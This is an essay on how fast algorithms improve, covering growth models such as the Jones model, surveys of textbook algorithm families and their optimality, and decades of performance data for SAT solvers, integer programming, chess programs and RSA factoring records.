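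If the model is right, technologies with more interactions between parts should improve more slowly. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested this on 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. They read 60 patents to find words, such as "prevent", that tend to appear where one part interferes with another, then counted six of these keywords in the patents for each technology. The rate of improvement correlated at 0.56 with the inverse of the count, so the count explains about a third of the variation. That is fair support for such a crude measure, but technologies with few interactions may also improve faster for other reasons.

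Basnet and Magee also cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation of why microchips are so much easier to improve than engines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts from one another. Machines that transmit a lot of power need matching parts and produce side effects that designers have to manage.

The model has two weaknesses when applied to algorithms. First, it assumes that designers work by random trial and error and keep the connections between parts fixed. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that intelligent designers should do better than random trial and error, and designers may also change the connections. Second, the model lets costs fall towards zero, whereas no algorithm can beat a proved lower bound. Even a comparison sort with independent parts could not get below log₂(n!) comparisons.

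### The Jones model

The models so far describe attempts one by one. In 1995 Charles Jones, the economist behind the recipes model, proposed a simpler description of a whole field, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given result takes half as much compute. Let L be the amount of research labour and Ȧ the rate at which A increases. The usual form of the model is

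Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much faster the field improves when more people work on it at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, roughly the percentage change in the rate of improvement when the level already reached rises by 1 per cent and labour stays the same. It is low when past successes have used up the easy ideas and high when they provide tools for finding new ones.

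What matters for growth is whether this elasticity is above or below 1. The percentage growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, so it falls over time if Ȧ rises more slowly than A does. With constant labour, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next four take:

| Elasticity | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 years | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
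| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 years | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, the times add up to less than three and a half years however many doublings there are, so efficiency would become infinite by then. That is impossible, so an elasticity above 1 must eventually fall.

The earlier models are special cases of this one. If ideas are drawn from a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x^β, the typical best idea follows Jones's formula with the same β and λ equal to 1. In the design model, β is γd. β is positive in both models, so progress fades unless the number of attempts keeps growing.

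Many fields keep adding researchers, which can hide falling returns. With an elasticity of 0.5 and λ equal to 1, a field needs 41 per cent more researchers for every doubling of efficiency to keep its growth rate constant. A straight trend line therefore doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as before, and it may continue only as long as the workforce grows. Estimates for industries from farming to semiconductors put the elasticity well below 1.

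AI adds a second feedback loop, because more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency by the elasticity of improvement with respect to capability. Growth accelerates by itself if this product plus the original elasticity exceeds 1. For example, if the original elasticity is 0.5, a loop strength of 0.3 brings the total to 0.8 and progress still fades, while a strength of 0.6 brings it to 1.1 and progress accelerates. So even AI systems that do all the research wouldn't necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, contrary to what the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965.

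The Jones model has two adjustable exponents, so it can fit almost any smooth curve. A sudden breakthrough after a long slowdown, with no change in effort, would be evidence against it. Error-correcting codes are a possible example, since turbo codes closed most of the remaining gap to the Shannon limit in one step. The model is therefore better suited to averages over many ideas than to a problem that depends on a single idea.

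### How a ceiling ends a growth spurt

The elasticity also can't stay constant if there is a hard limit on efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. If it already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, researchers can at most double its speed, however good they are.

Suppose the rate of improvement is also proportional to the fraction of the ceiling that remains. If the elasticity is 1.5 far below the ceiling, it falls to 1 when efficiency reaches a third of the ceiling. Improvement in a method that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling can therefore accelerate for more than eight doublings before it slows. The kernel starts above a third of its ceiling, so its improvement slows from the start.

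The ceiling would be hard to detect in early data. At a tenth of the ceiling, the elasticity is still 1.39, and few real measurements are precise enough to distinguish that from 1.5. A forecaster who fitted a constant elasticity to the first six doublings would predict an explosion, although fewer than four doublings remained. Knowing where the ceiling is would help much more than a better fit to past data, so lower bounds are very useful when they exist.

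Growth can also stall because only part of a system improves. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for only the second. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. No improvement to the second step can bring the total below 50. At first, a 1 per cent gain in that step raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent, but after the hundredfold improvement, the same gain adds only about 0.01 per cent.

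Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test. They therefore think growth spurts are likely, each lasting until the parts that AI can't yet improve account for most of the cost. If overall efficiency kept accelerating long after the easily checked parts had stopped improving, that would be evidence against this account.

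### Hanson's hardware conjecture

The economist Robin Hanson noticed that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as computer hardware over several decades. This surprised him because huge companies build hardware, while small groups of researchers, who copy and adapt each other's work, devise most algorithms. Hanson suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most take too much computation to explore until computers improve. If so, the pace of hardware improvement would also set the pace for algorithms.

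In the search models, better hardware allows more draws. With Pareto draws, the best idea improves at a rate equal to the growth rate of the number of draws, divided by β. Algorithms would therefore improve as fast as hardware only if β were about 1, which means a very heavy tail or, in the design model, components that are independent and fairly easy to improve. With a larger β, hardware growth could still determine the rate of algorithmic progress, but algorithms would improve more slowly than chips.

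Hanson later added a second possibility, that researchers already know better algorithms but can't use them on small machines, as happened with Gallager's error-correcting codes.

The speed at which chips carry out one step after another has grown slowly in recent years, while the number of steps they can carry out at once has kept rising. If Hanson's conjecture is right, algorithms that can use many processors should keep improving at the old rate while others slow down. Equally fast progress in both kinds would count against the conjecture, as would rapid algorithmic progress long after all hardware had stopped improving.

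*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some more direct evidence. It catalogues 36 innovations behind two leading open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute researchers used in the paper that introduced each one. Among the innovations that used a significant amount, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. This fits Hanson's conjecture, but it would also happen if researchers simply used whatever machines they had.

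The rest of Barnett's data suggest that compute was often not the constraint. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost none, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and so needed no large training runs. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a type of AI chip that leading companies use by the tens of thousands. These figures leave out later tests at larger scale, as well as failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successes.

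The conjecture is more convincing over decades than over years. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer in 2017, used a single machine with eight graphics chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Many groups could have afforded that machine, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain why the idea came in 2017 and not a year or two earlier. But in 2004, a machine that fast would have been comparable to the world's best supercomputer, and hardly anyone could have used it for days to test a new kind of neural network.

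If experiments limit the pace of research, adding AI researchers will speed up progress less than proportionally, because they will have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck, but attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute have so far been inconclusive.

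## Surveys of textbook algorithms: how many improved and how many are optimal

Problems that fit each of these models of research are easy to find, so single cases can't show which pattern is usual. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had added far more speed than faster processors. Its evidence came from one type of program, linear solvers. To find out how typical such cases are, Sherry and Thompson surveyed the algorithms that computer science textbooks teach.

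### Counting improvements in 113 families

Sherry and Thompson compared the syllabuses of 20 leading university programmes and chose 11 fields that many of them cover, from cryptography to bioinformatics. From each field they took one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57 books, as some fields are too young to have early ones. They counted each problem discussed in a textbook as an algorithm family if at least one research paper had addressed it, which excluded classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They then traced the history of each family through more than 1,137 research papers.

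They ended up with 113 families of about eight algorithms each. They count an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the growth rate in the worst case (the hardest input of each size). The average family has had 1.44 such improvements since its first algorithm, so only about 160 of the roughly 900 algorithms qualify. Many of the others may still have been useful, for example because they were simpler or ran faster on typical inputs.

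To compare algorithms with hardware, they turned each family's total gain into an annual rate. If the first algorithm takes S₁ steps on an input of size n and the best one takes S₂, the rate over t years is

(S₁/S₂)^(1/t) − 1.

The result depends heavily on n. Suppose a family went from n² steps to n over 50 years. The last column of the table gives the annual rate for that one discovery, next to the survey's figures for the 110 families whose formulas could be compared.

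| Input size | Median family, gain per year | Families that outpaced hardware | One step from n² to n in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% | 15% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 32% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 51% |

Gains from better algorithms are larger for larger inputs, because a slower growth rate saves more steps as the input grows. Sherry and Thompson give the example of nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored point closest to a new one. The gain there is about 15-fold for a hundred points and nearly 4 million-fold for a hundred million. For the median algorithm family, the gain exceeds that from hardware only when inputs reach about a trillion items.

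### Two clusters and rare steps

Few algorithm families improved at close to the median rate. Just under half improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year.

To reach that second cluster, a family almost has to go from exponential to polynomial time, such as from 2ⁿ to n³. A rate of 1,000 per cent means an 11-fold gain every year, which compounds to about 10⁵² over 50 years. Going from n³ to n gives a gain of only 10¹² for a million items, while going from 2ⁿ to n³ gives about 10²⁹² for just a thousand. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares exponential problems to combination locks: a thief could try every setting of a lock with four dials, but not of one with 50. Since 31 per cent of the families started out exponential, many had room for a gain of this kind.

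The annual rates also make progress look smoother than it was. Chips got faster almost every year, but the typical algorithm family improved only once or twice in several decades. Between 1940 and 2019, a problem whose best algorithm took n³ steps had a 1.55 per cent chance per year of moving to n², or about one in seven per decade. The chance of moving from n² to n was 0.5 per cent per year.

This jumpiness comes partly from the definition, since gradual tuning that makes a program 5 per cent faster each year doesn't change its growth rate, and so the survey wouldn't count it. But the big steps seem to be real. For 65 per cent of the families, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps the first and last algorithms take, including constant factors, and found that the gains hardly changed. They warn that constant factors may matter more in the remaining families, because the most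 complicated algorithms are the most likely to have huge constants and their steps are the hardest to count.

The data also contain mistakes. For building optimal binary search trees, the survey lists Donald Knuth's 1971 method as taking n³ steps and Hu and Tucker's method from the same year as taking n log n. Knuth's method actually takes n² steps, and Hu and Tucker's solves only the special case in which all the data are stored at the ends of the branches. A few errors like this wouldn't change the overall distribution much, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

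### The decline since the 1970s

In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families known at the time. That share fell steadily to 7 per cent in the 2010s.

Sherry and Thompson don't claim to know why improvement slowed. Some algorithm families may already have been optimal. Researchers may have "fished out" the easy ideas, as the models of repeated draws predict. Or they may have moved to approximate algorithms, although the slowdown could also have caused that move.

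Liu, whose thesis Thompson supervised, tested the explanation that many families were already optimal. For each of the 113 families, Liu searched the literature for the highest proven lower bound and compared it with the best known algorithm.

### Matrix chain multiplication

One of Liu's examples is the problem of multiplying a series of matrices in the order that takes the least computation. Suppose A has 6 rows and 5 columns, B has 5 rows and 8 columns, and C has 8 rows and 4 columns. Computing AB first and then multiplying by C takes 6 × 5 × 8 + 6 × 8 × 4 = 432 multiplications. Computing BC first takes 5 × 8 × 4 + 6 × 5 × 4 = 280. The result is the same either way, so a compiler that picks the better order saves about 35% of the multiplications.

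The brute-force method is to try every order. Three matrices have only two, but ten have 4,862 and twenty have about 1.8 billion.

In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole showed how to find the best order for multiplying a chain of n matrices in about n³ steps. He used dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman had introduced twenty years earlier. The algorithm finds the fewest operations needed to multiply each stretch of neighbouring matrices, starting with the shortest. For a longer stretch, it tries each place where the last multiplication could go and adds the operations for that multiplication to the counts already in its table for the two parts. For twenty matrices, it checks 1,330 split points instead of 1.8 billion orders.

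In the early 1980s, T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced the running time to n log n by turning the problem into geometry. For the example above, they would label the corners of a four-sided figure 6, 5, 8 and 4. Each order of multiplication corresponds to one way of cutting the figure into triangles, and the product of a triangle's three corners is the number of multiplications it adds. Cutting from 6 to 8 gives 240 + 192 = 432, and cutting from 5 to 4 gives 160 + 120 = 280. Hu and Shing found a fast way to choose the best cuts for a figure with any number of sides.

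For about ten years, the only lower bound was the trivial one of n steps, since a program has to read all the dimensions. Then Prakash Ramanan proved that cutting up the polygon takes at least n log n steps and extended the result to matrices. Bradford and two colleagues found a more direct proof in 1995. As with sorting, bounds of this kind assume a restricted set of operations. The lower bound now matched the upper bound, so no later algorithm limited to those operations can have a better worst-case growth rate.

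According to *On the Parenthesisations of Matrix Chains* (2023), the original proof of one of Hu and Shing's lemmas was wrong, but the result holds with a corrected proof. Another algorithm takes n log m steps, where m is the number of times the dimensions fall and then rise again, so it is faster than n log n when m is small.

Sherry and Thompson put matrix-chain multiplication in the cluster of algorithm families that gained over 1,000 per cent a year. That rate depends on starting from brute force and assuming chains of at least a thousand matrices. For ten matrices, the table method checks 165 split points instead of 4,862 multiplication orders, which is a substantial gain but far smaller than the one in the survey.

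### How many families are optimal

Liu found that 64 per cent of the families have matching upper and lower bounds and another 15 per cent have bounds that nearly match. If the conjectures behind some of the bounds are true, only four of the 113 families could still improve from exponential to polynomial time, the kind of progress that produced the fastest cluster.

The main part of the finding is well supported. Of the 82 families whose upper and lower bounds are both linear or a higher power of n, 50 are optimal, and 32 of those 50 have an algorithm that takes about n steps. For most of these 32, as for maximum subarray, the lower bound is the time it takes to read the input, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture.

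The label "close" is much looser. Liu uses it whenever the best algorithm is above the lower bound by a factor that grows more slowly than n. That factor could be √n, which is a thousandfold gap when n is a million. Matrix multiplication also fits the label. If n is the number of entries in a matrix, the best method in 2021 took about n^1.19 steps, and the lower bound was n. OpenAI's 2026 algorithm cut the exponent to about 1.125, so a problem labeled "close" could still be improved.

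The figure of 64 per cent isn't entirely settled. Thompson's keynote abstract, *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), gives "nearly two-thirds", while *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), also from Thompson's group, gives "around half", citing the same thesis and an unpublished follow-up.

About 15 per cent of the lower bounds, including all those from after the 2000s, rest on an unproved conjecture. The conjecture is usually P ≠ NP, which is still open. Two entries rest on SETH, which OpenAI's algorithm has since refuted. They are edit distance and maximum flow, the problem of finding how much traffic a network can carry from one point to another. If we stop counting both as optimal, the share of optimal families falls only to 62 per cent.

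The entry for maximum flow was wrong long before that. Liu gives it a lower bound of n², but in 2022 Li Chen and five colleagues published an algorithm whose number of steps grows only slightly faster than the size of the network. The error came not from SETH but from using a bound from a paper about harder versions of the problem, such as updating the answer whenever the network changes. A family can therefore look optimal because someone has matched an algorithm with a bound for a different problem.

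### Intractable problems that count as optimal

In 22 of the families, both bounds are in Liu's "exponential" category. Most of these problems are NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would prove that P = NP. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. Liu treats the bounds for such problems as tight.

Leaving these families out hardly changes the percentage, because 50 out of 82 is still 61 per cent. But they are optimal only in a very weak sense. P ≠ NP rules out any algorithm whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of n, but it does not rule out algorithms in the huge range between those and 2ⁿ. The algorithm that refuted SETH falls in that range, and Liu would classify it as exponential, like exhaustive search.

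Sherry and Thompson's rules also hide progress on these problems. A change from one exponential running time to another doesn't count as an improvement, because large inputs remain out of reach. This is reasonable for a traveling salesman problem with a million cities but misleading for one with twenty. Checking every round trip through twenty cities means trying about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A method that Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs around 4 × 10⁸ steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

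Some algorithm families that seem not to have improved did improve, and some that seem to have reached their limit may still have plenty of room for improvement.

### Does success explain the slowdown?

Liu suggests that the slowdown "may in fact prove to be a triumph in disguise", and a rough calculation supports part of this. About eight of the 113 families (7 per cent) improved in the 2010s. If 64 per cent of the families are optimal, only about 41 could still improve, so at most a fifth of the families with room left improved that decade. Measured this way, the drop from the 1970s is much smaller than in the raw figures.

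This is still a drop from the 1970s, when about a third of all families improved. That figure counts families that were already optimal, so the rate among those that could still improve must have been higher. If the true share of optimal families is closer to half, even more of the decline is left to explain. Reaching the limit probably accounts for a large part of the slowdown, and either harder ideas or less attention must account for the rest.

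The sample is also a poor guide to problems outside textbooks. Textbooks tend to leave out problems that have no good solution or were posed only recently. Liu acknowledges that textbook problems are likely to be very well studied. Researchers have had decades to find better algorithms and matching bounds for them, so the share of optimal families is probably lower among less familiar problems, perhaps much lower.

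Sherry and Thompson also left out problems with no exact answer, such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph. Most machine learning problems are of this type. Their figures are therefore good evidence about how progress on precisely stated problems changes over time, but weak evidence about how a new line of AI research will progress.

### Parallel algorithms and memory

Thompson's group has since surveyed several kinds of progress that the original study excluded, which helps to show where researchers' attention went.

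Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s, parallel algorithms have improved for more problems than sequential algorithms have. According to Li and colleagues, spreading the work over many processors usually gives a 10- to 100-fold speedup on a personal computer and up to about a millionfold speedup on a supercomputer. The timing is consistent with researchers moving away from sequential algorithms, but it doesn't show whether they did so because they had run out of good ideas.

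Memory is a better example of possible neglect. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much working memory more than 800 algorithms need beyond their input and output. It uses almost the same families as earlier work, but splits some of them, which brings the total to 118. In nearly 80 per cent of these families, nobody has improved on the growth rate of the first algorithm's memory use.

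Much of this is probably because the first algorithm was already good. In 84 per cent of the families, the most memory-efficient algorithm needs working memory that grows no faster than the input. But only 14 per cent of the papers that introduced an algorithm analysed its memory use, and memory use is hard to improve when few researchers measure it. Rome and colleagues name ten families where they expect progress once the problem gets attention, because researchers have cut memory use in many similar cases. If attention does bring progress, that would show that neglect had held those families back.

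In 17 per cent of the families, the fastest algorithm isn't the one that uses the least memory. Maximum subarray was briefly like this, because Shamos's n log n method was faster than the earlier methods but needed slightly more memory. Kadane's algorithm then proved best in both time and memory.

### Approximate answers

Approximation can make problems practical when they look too hard to solve exactly. For the travelling salesman problem with n stops, one algorithm takes about n³ steps and finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one, provided a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Li and colleagues say this algorithm can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes.

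They collected 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems. Accepting an approximate answer makes between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems solvable in polynomial time, and raises the share of all problems with a linear-time algorithm from 35 to 43 per cent. The gains tend to be either enormous or negligible, and only about a fifth of the problems have benefited significantly.

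Accepting a larger error seldom allows a faster algorithm. When Li and colleagues relaxed the limit from a constant error to any reasonable one, only one problem, set cover, moved into a faster class. Set cover is the task of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. An algorithm for it takes about n² steps but can choose about log n times as many sets as needed.

Sixty of the problems have no approximation algorithms, some because they ask a yes-or-no question and others because few researchers have tried to find one. The low overall share therefore doesn't mean that approximation is impossible for all the rest. In each decade since the 1970s, researchers have improved approximation algorithms for between 8 and 12 per cent of the problems, with no decline like the one for exact algorithms. Li (2024), in *On Algorithmic Progress in Data Structures and Approximation Algorithms*,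 found that improvements to data structures, the ways programs organize stored information, have slowly become rarer.

Li and colleagues conclude from their results that many of the functions neural networks learn will probably lack error guarantees, because networks also give approximate answers and few classic problems have approximations with a guaranteed error. This seems right, but a method can work very well on the inputs people care about even if nobody can prove anything about its worst case.

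The largest remaining gap in the surveys is average-case performance. Algorithm Wiki, the group's website, lists no survey of how algorithms perform on typical inputs. Quicksort, from around 1960, takes n² steps in the worst case, so it counts as no improvement on mergesort, but it is often faster in practice. The travelling salesman problem is a more extreme example. Researchers have found the optimal route through 85,900 stops, using 136 years of processor time and some analysis specific to that one case. The worst-case formula for the 1962 method gives more than 2⁸⁵⁹⁰⁰ steps for that many stops.

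## Decades of performance data on SAT, optimisation, chess and factoring

For a few problems, competitions and software companies have measured for decades how fast programs run on the inputs people actually give them. Grace (2013) collected many of these records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to get an idea of how fast an advanced AI might improve once its own algorithms became a research problem.

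### Six domains in 2013

Grace counted chess and Go as a single domain.

| Problem | Progress up to 2013 | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (SAT) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Little or none |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | About half |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Varied | About half |
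| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | None |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Overall, Grace concluded that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. So if faster chips doubled performance ten times over some period, better algorithms doubled it another five to ten times. Most improvements were small, and the curves were fairly smooth on a scale of years.

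Some of the domains fall well outside that range. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, then on a logarithmic scale the 15 per cent yearly gain in SAT is only 40 per cent as large as the hardware gain, while the yearly doubling in mixed integer programming is twice as large.

Grace also warned that people tend to write about problems that have improved quickly. For example, João Marques-Silva, who helped write an early SAT solver, collected solving times to illustrate the field's progress. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Competitions are a fairer sample because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, the best time fell by 35 per cent in two years, or 19 per cent a year, which is slightly above the range in the report's own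 summary.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace later helped to found, repeats the 50 to 100 per cent estimate "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* and notes that the data stop in 2013. Better evidence now exists for several of the domains.

### SAT solvers on old and new machines

In the early 1990s, the main type of SAT solver set one variable at a time, worked out which other settings this forced, and backed up when it reached a contradiction. Suppose it sets a, b, c and d to true, in that order, and the contradiction comes only from a and d. The solver could run into the same contradiction repeatedly as it backed up and tried other values for b and c. Solvers from the late 1990s instead identify the settings that caused the contradiction, add a clause that forbids setting both a and d to true, and jump back to a. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning,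 is still the basis of most solvers.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared progress in SAT-solving algorithms with progress in hardware. The researchers ran three old and three modern solvers on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of 200 problems each one solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
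|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The old solvers averaged 80 solved problems on the new computer, and the new solvers averaged 94 on the old one. Over twenty years, better algorithms therefore helped at least as much as better hardware, which puts SAT at the top of Grace's range or just above it.

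New hardware and new solvers together helped far more than either alone. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27 and new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. Part of this may come from the choice of problems. Many are of medium difficulty, so a modest speedup makes few of them solvable, while a larger one makes many solvable at once.

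But that can't explain why the rankings changed. Siege was the worst of the old solvers on the 1999 machine and the best of them on the 2019 machine, and the same is true of MapleSAT among the new ones. If the solvers differed in speed only by fixed factors, their order would be the same on both machines. These are scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. Some algorithmic progress was useful only because hardware had improved, as Hanson's second conjecture suggests.

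Fichte and colleagues caution that other solvers or problems might give a different result. They also left out solvers that use many processors at once, because the old computer couldn't run them properly.

SAT competitions since then suggest progress has continued. Armin Biere and colleagues have run past winners on a single modern computer, and the later winners generally solve more problems. In 2025, AI agents at Nvidia improved the previous year's solvers enough to beat the human-written winners of the 2025 competition.

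Grace's data contain one sign of diminishing returns. Solvers got faster by 24 per cent a year on problems that initially took more than 100 seconds, compared with 9 per cent on those that took less than a second. If that pattern holds, progress on any one problem slows as its solving time falls. The field as a whole can keep progressing because more hard problems become solvable.

### Mixed integer programming

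Airlines use mixed integer programming to assign crews to flights, and manufacturers use it to plan production. The task is to find the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier linear programming problem. If the answer is to open 2.5 warehouses, the solver splits the problem in two, one with at most two warehouses and one with at least three. It drops a subproblem if the best answer there, even with fractions allowed, is worse than a valid plan it has already found.

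Cutting planes reduce branching. Suppose x and y are whole numbers and 2x + 2y can be at most 5. The left side is always even, so it can be at most 4, which means x + y can be at most 2. This tighter constraint rules out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones.

In 2022 Thorsten Koch and colleagues published a comparison of solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made solvers a further 9 times faster or so for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed integer programming. On Grace's measure, which compares the number of doublings, the algorithmic gains were 73 per cent as large as the hardware gains for linear programming and 131 per cent as large for mixed integer programming. The averages for algorithms are probably too low, because the old solvers could not solve many of the problems that a modern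 solver finishes in seconds.

A factor of 50 in 20 years is 22 per cent a year, far below the yearly doubling that Grace reported. Older estimates are much higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015 on unchanged hardware, or 76 per cent a year. Such figures come from multiplying the gains of successive versions of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. Hernandez and Brown note that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark for the linear programming part of this record and had a reason to show large gains. But the benchmark's time limit made the old solvers look faster than they were, because it cut their longest runs short.

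Progress also seems to have slowed. CPLEX became about 29,000 times faster between 1991 and 2007, which leaves a factor of about 27 for the next eight years. The yearly gain therefore fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent. A 1998 release made CPLEX roughly ten times faster, mostly by implementing ideas that mathematicians had published over the previous few decades. Some of the fast early progress was therefore a one-time gain from applying neglected theory.

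*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude and says no single technique explains it. Graphics chips may now add to this gain, since newer linear programming methods can use them well.

### Chess programs at equal hardware

Chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent of the available points, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76 per cent. Faster hardware raises a program's rating because it can look further ahead. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of the program Belle against each other that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Each extra level of search, which takes about six times as much computation, added about 200 points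 up to a rating of 2,000 and fewer after that.

Comparing chess programs on equivalent machines separates software gains from hardware gains. On one such list, the best program of 2013, Komodo, was rated 256 points higher than the best of 2006, Rybka 1.1. Grace quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling a computer's speed adds 60 points. By that rule, the software improvement was equivalent to just over four doublings, or a roughly 19-fold increase in computing speed over seven years.

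Progress was less steady than this average suggests. Two new versions of Rybka, in 2006 and 2008, produced large jumps, while a dozen other changes at the top of the list made little difference to the top rating. In 2020, the free program Stockfish gained about 100 points on the same processors when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. Between jumps, Stockfish's developers test each proposed change over thousands of games on volunteers' computers. Most of the changes they accept add a few points at most.

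Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that an ordinary desktop computer from 1994 running Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played as well as IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But nobody in 1994 could have developed Stockfish the way it was developed, because the testing takes so much computing power.

### Factoring records

Many websites rely on RSA encryption, which is secure only if nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. The methods behind the modern records look for two numbers whose squares differ by a multiple of the number being factored. To factor 1,649, for example, one can start with 41² and 43², which leave remainders of 32 and 200 when divided by 1,649. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the squares of 114 and 80 differ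 by a multiple of 1,649. The largest number that divides both 1,649 and 114 − 80 = 34 is 17, which gives the factorisation 1,649 = 17 × 97.

For large numbers, the slow part of factoring is sieving, the search for enough remainders that have only small prime factors. A second stage solves a huge set of linear equations to choose remainders whose product is a square. The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed from 1988 onwards, works with smaller values than the older quadratic sieve, and smaller values are more likely to have only small prime factors. By the standard formulas, going from 129 digits to 250 multiplies the work by nearly 300 million for the quadratic sieve but by only just over a million for the number field sieve.

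The table shows some of the records for numbers with no special form, with computing times where they are known.

| Number | Date | Digits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | 129 | |
| RSA-130 | April 1996 | 130 | |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | 155 | |
| RSA-200 | May 2005 | 200 | |
| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 232 | Almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 240 | |
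| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 250 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 3 September 2026 | 260 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 19 September 2026 | 270 | 30 GPU-years |

The first factoring record used the quadratic sieve and all the rest used the number field sieve. The smooth trend of 5.5 digits a year described in Grace's report ended at about the time it came out. The record rose by only 18 digits in the ten years after 2009. It then stayed the same for six and a half years before rising by 20 digits in 16 days.

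Only part of this is due to better methods. The formula implies that RSA-250 needed about six times as much work as RSA-768, but it took only 2,700 core-years (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). A year on one processor core therefore achieved about 4.5 times as much in 2020 as in 2009. Faster cores account for some of that, and better software and settings for the rest.

In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on the previous record, told Scientific American that factoring it should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. Both researchers used AI agents to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips. Eisele (2026) reports in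 *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the second run took ten days.

By the same formula, RSA-896 would have taken around 18,000 core-years on the processors of 2020, so each graphics chip did the work of about 600 cores. The gain came from hardware and the programming needed to use it, with no new factoring algorithm. The chips and the method had been available for years. This suggests that the record did not advance because rewriting the software took more skilled work than anyone wanted to do, and AI agents greatly reduced that work.

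Small comparisons can mislead about the source of a gain. On the same home computer, Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 100-digit number in an hour and a half with one program and in under eight minutes with another. The first program did its steps one after another, while the second ran 12 threads at once, so the twelvefold gain can't be credited to software alone.

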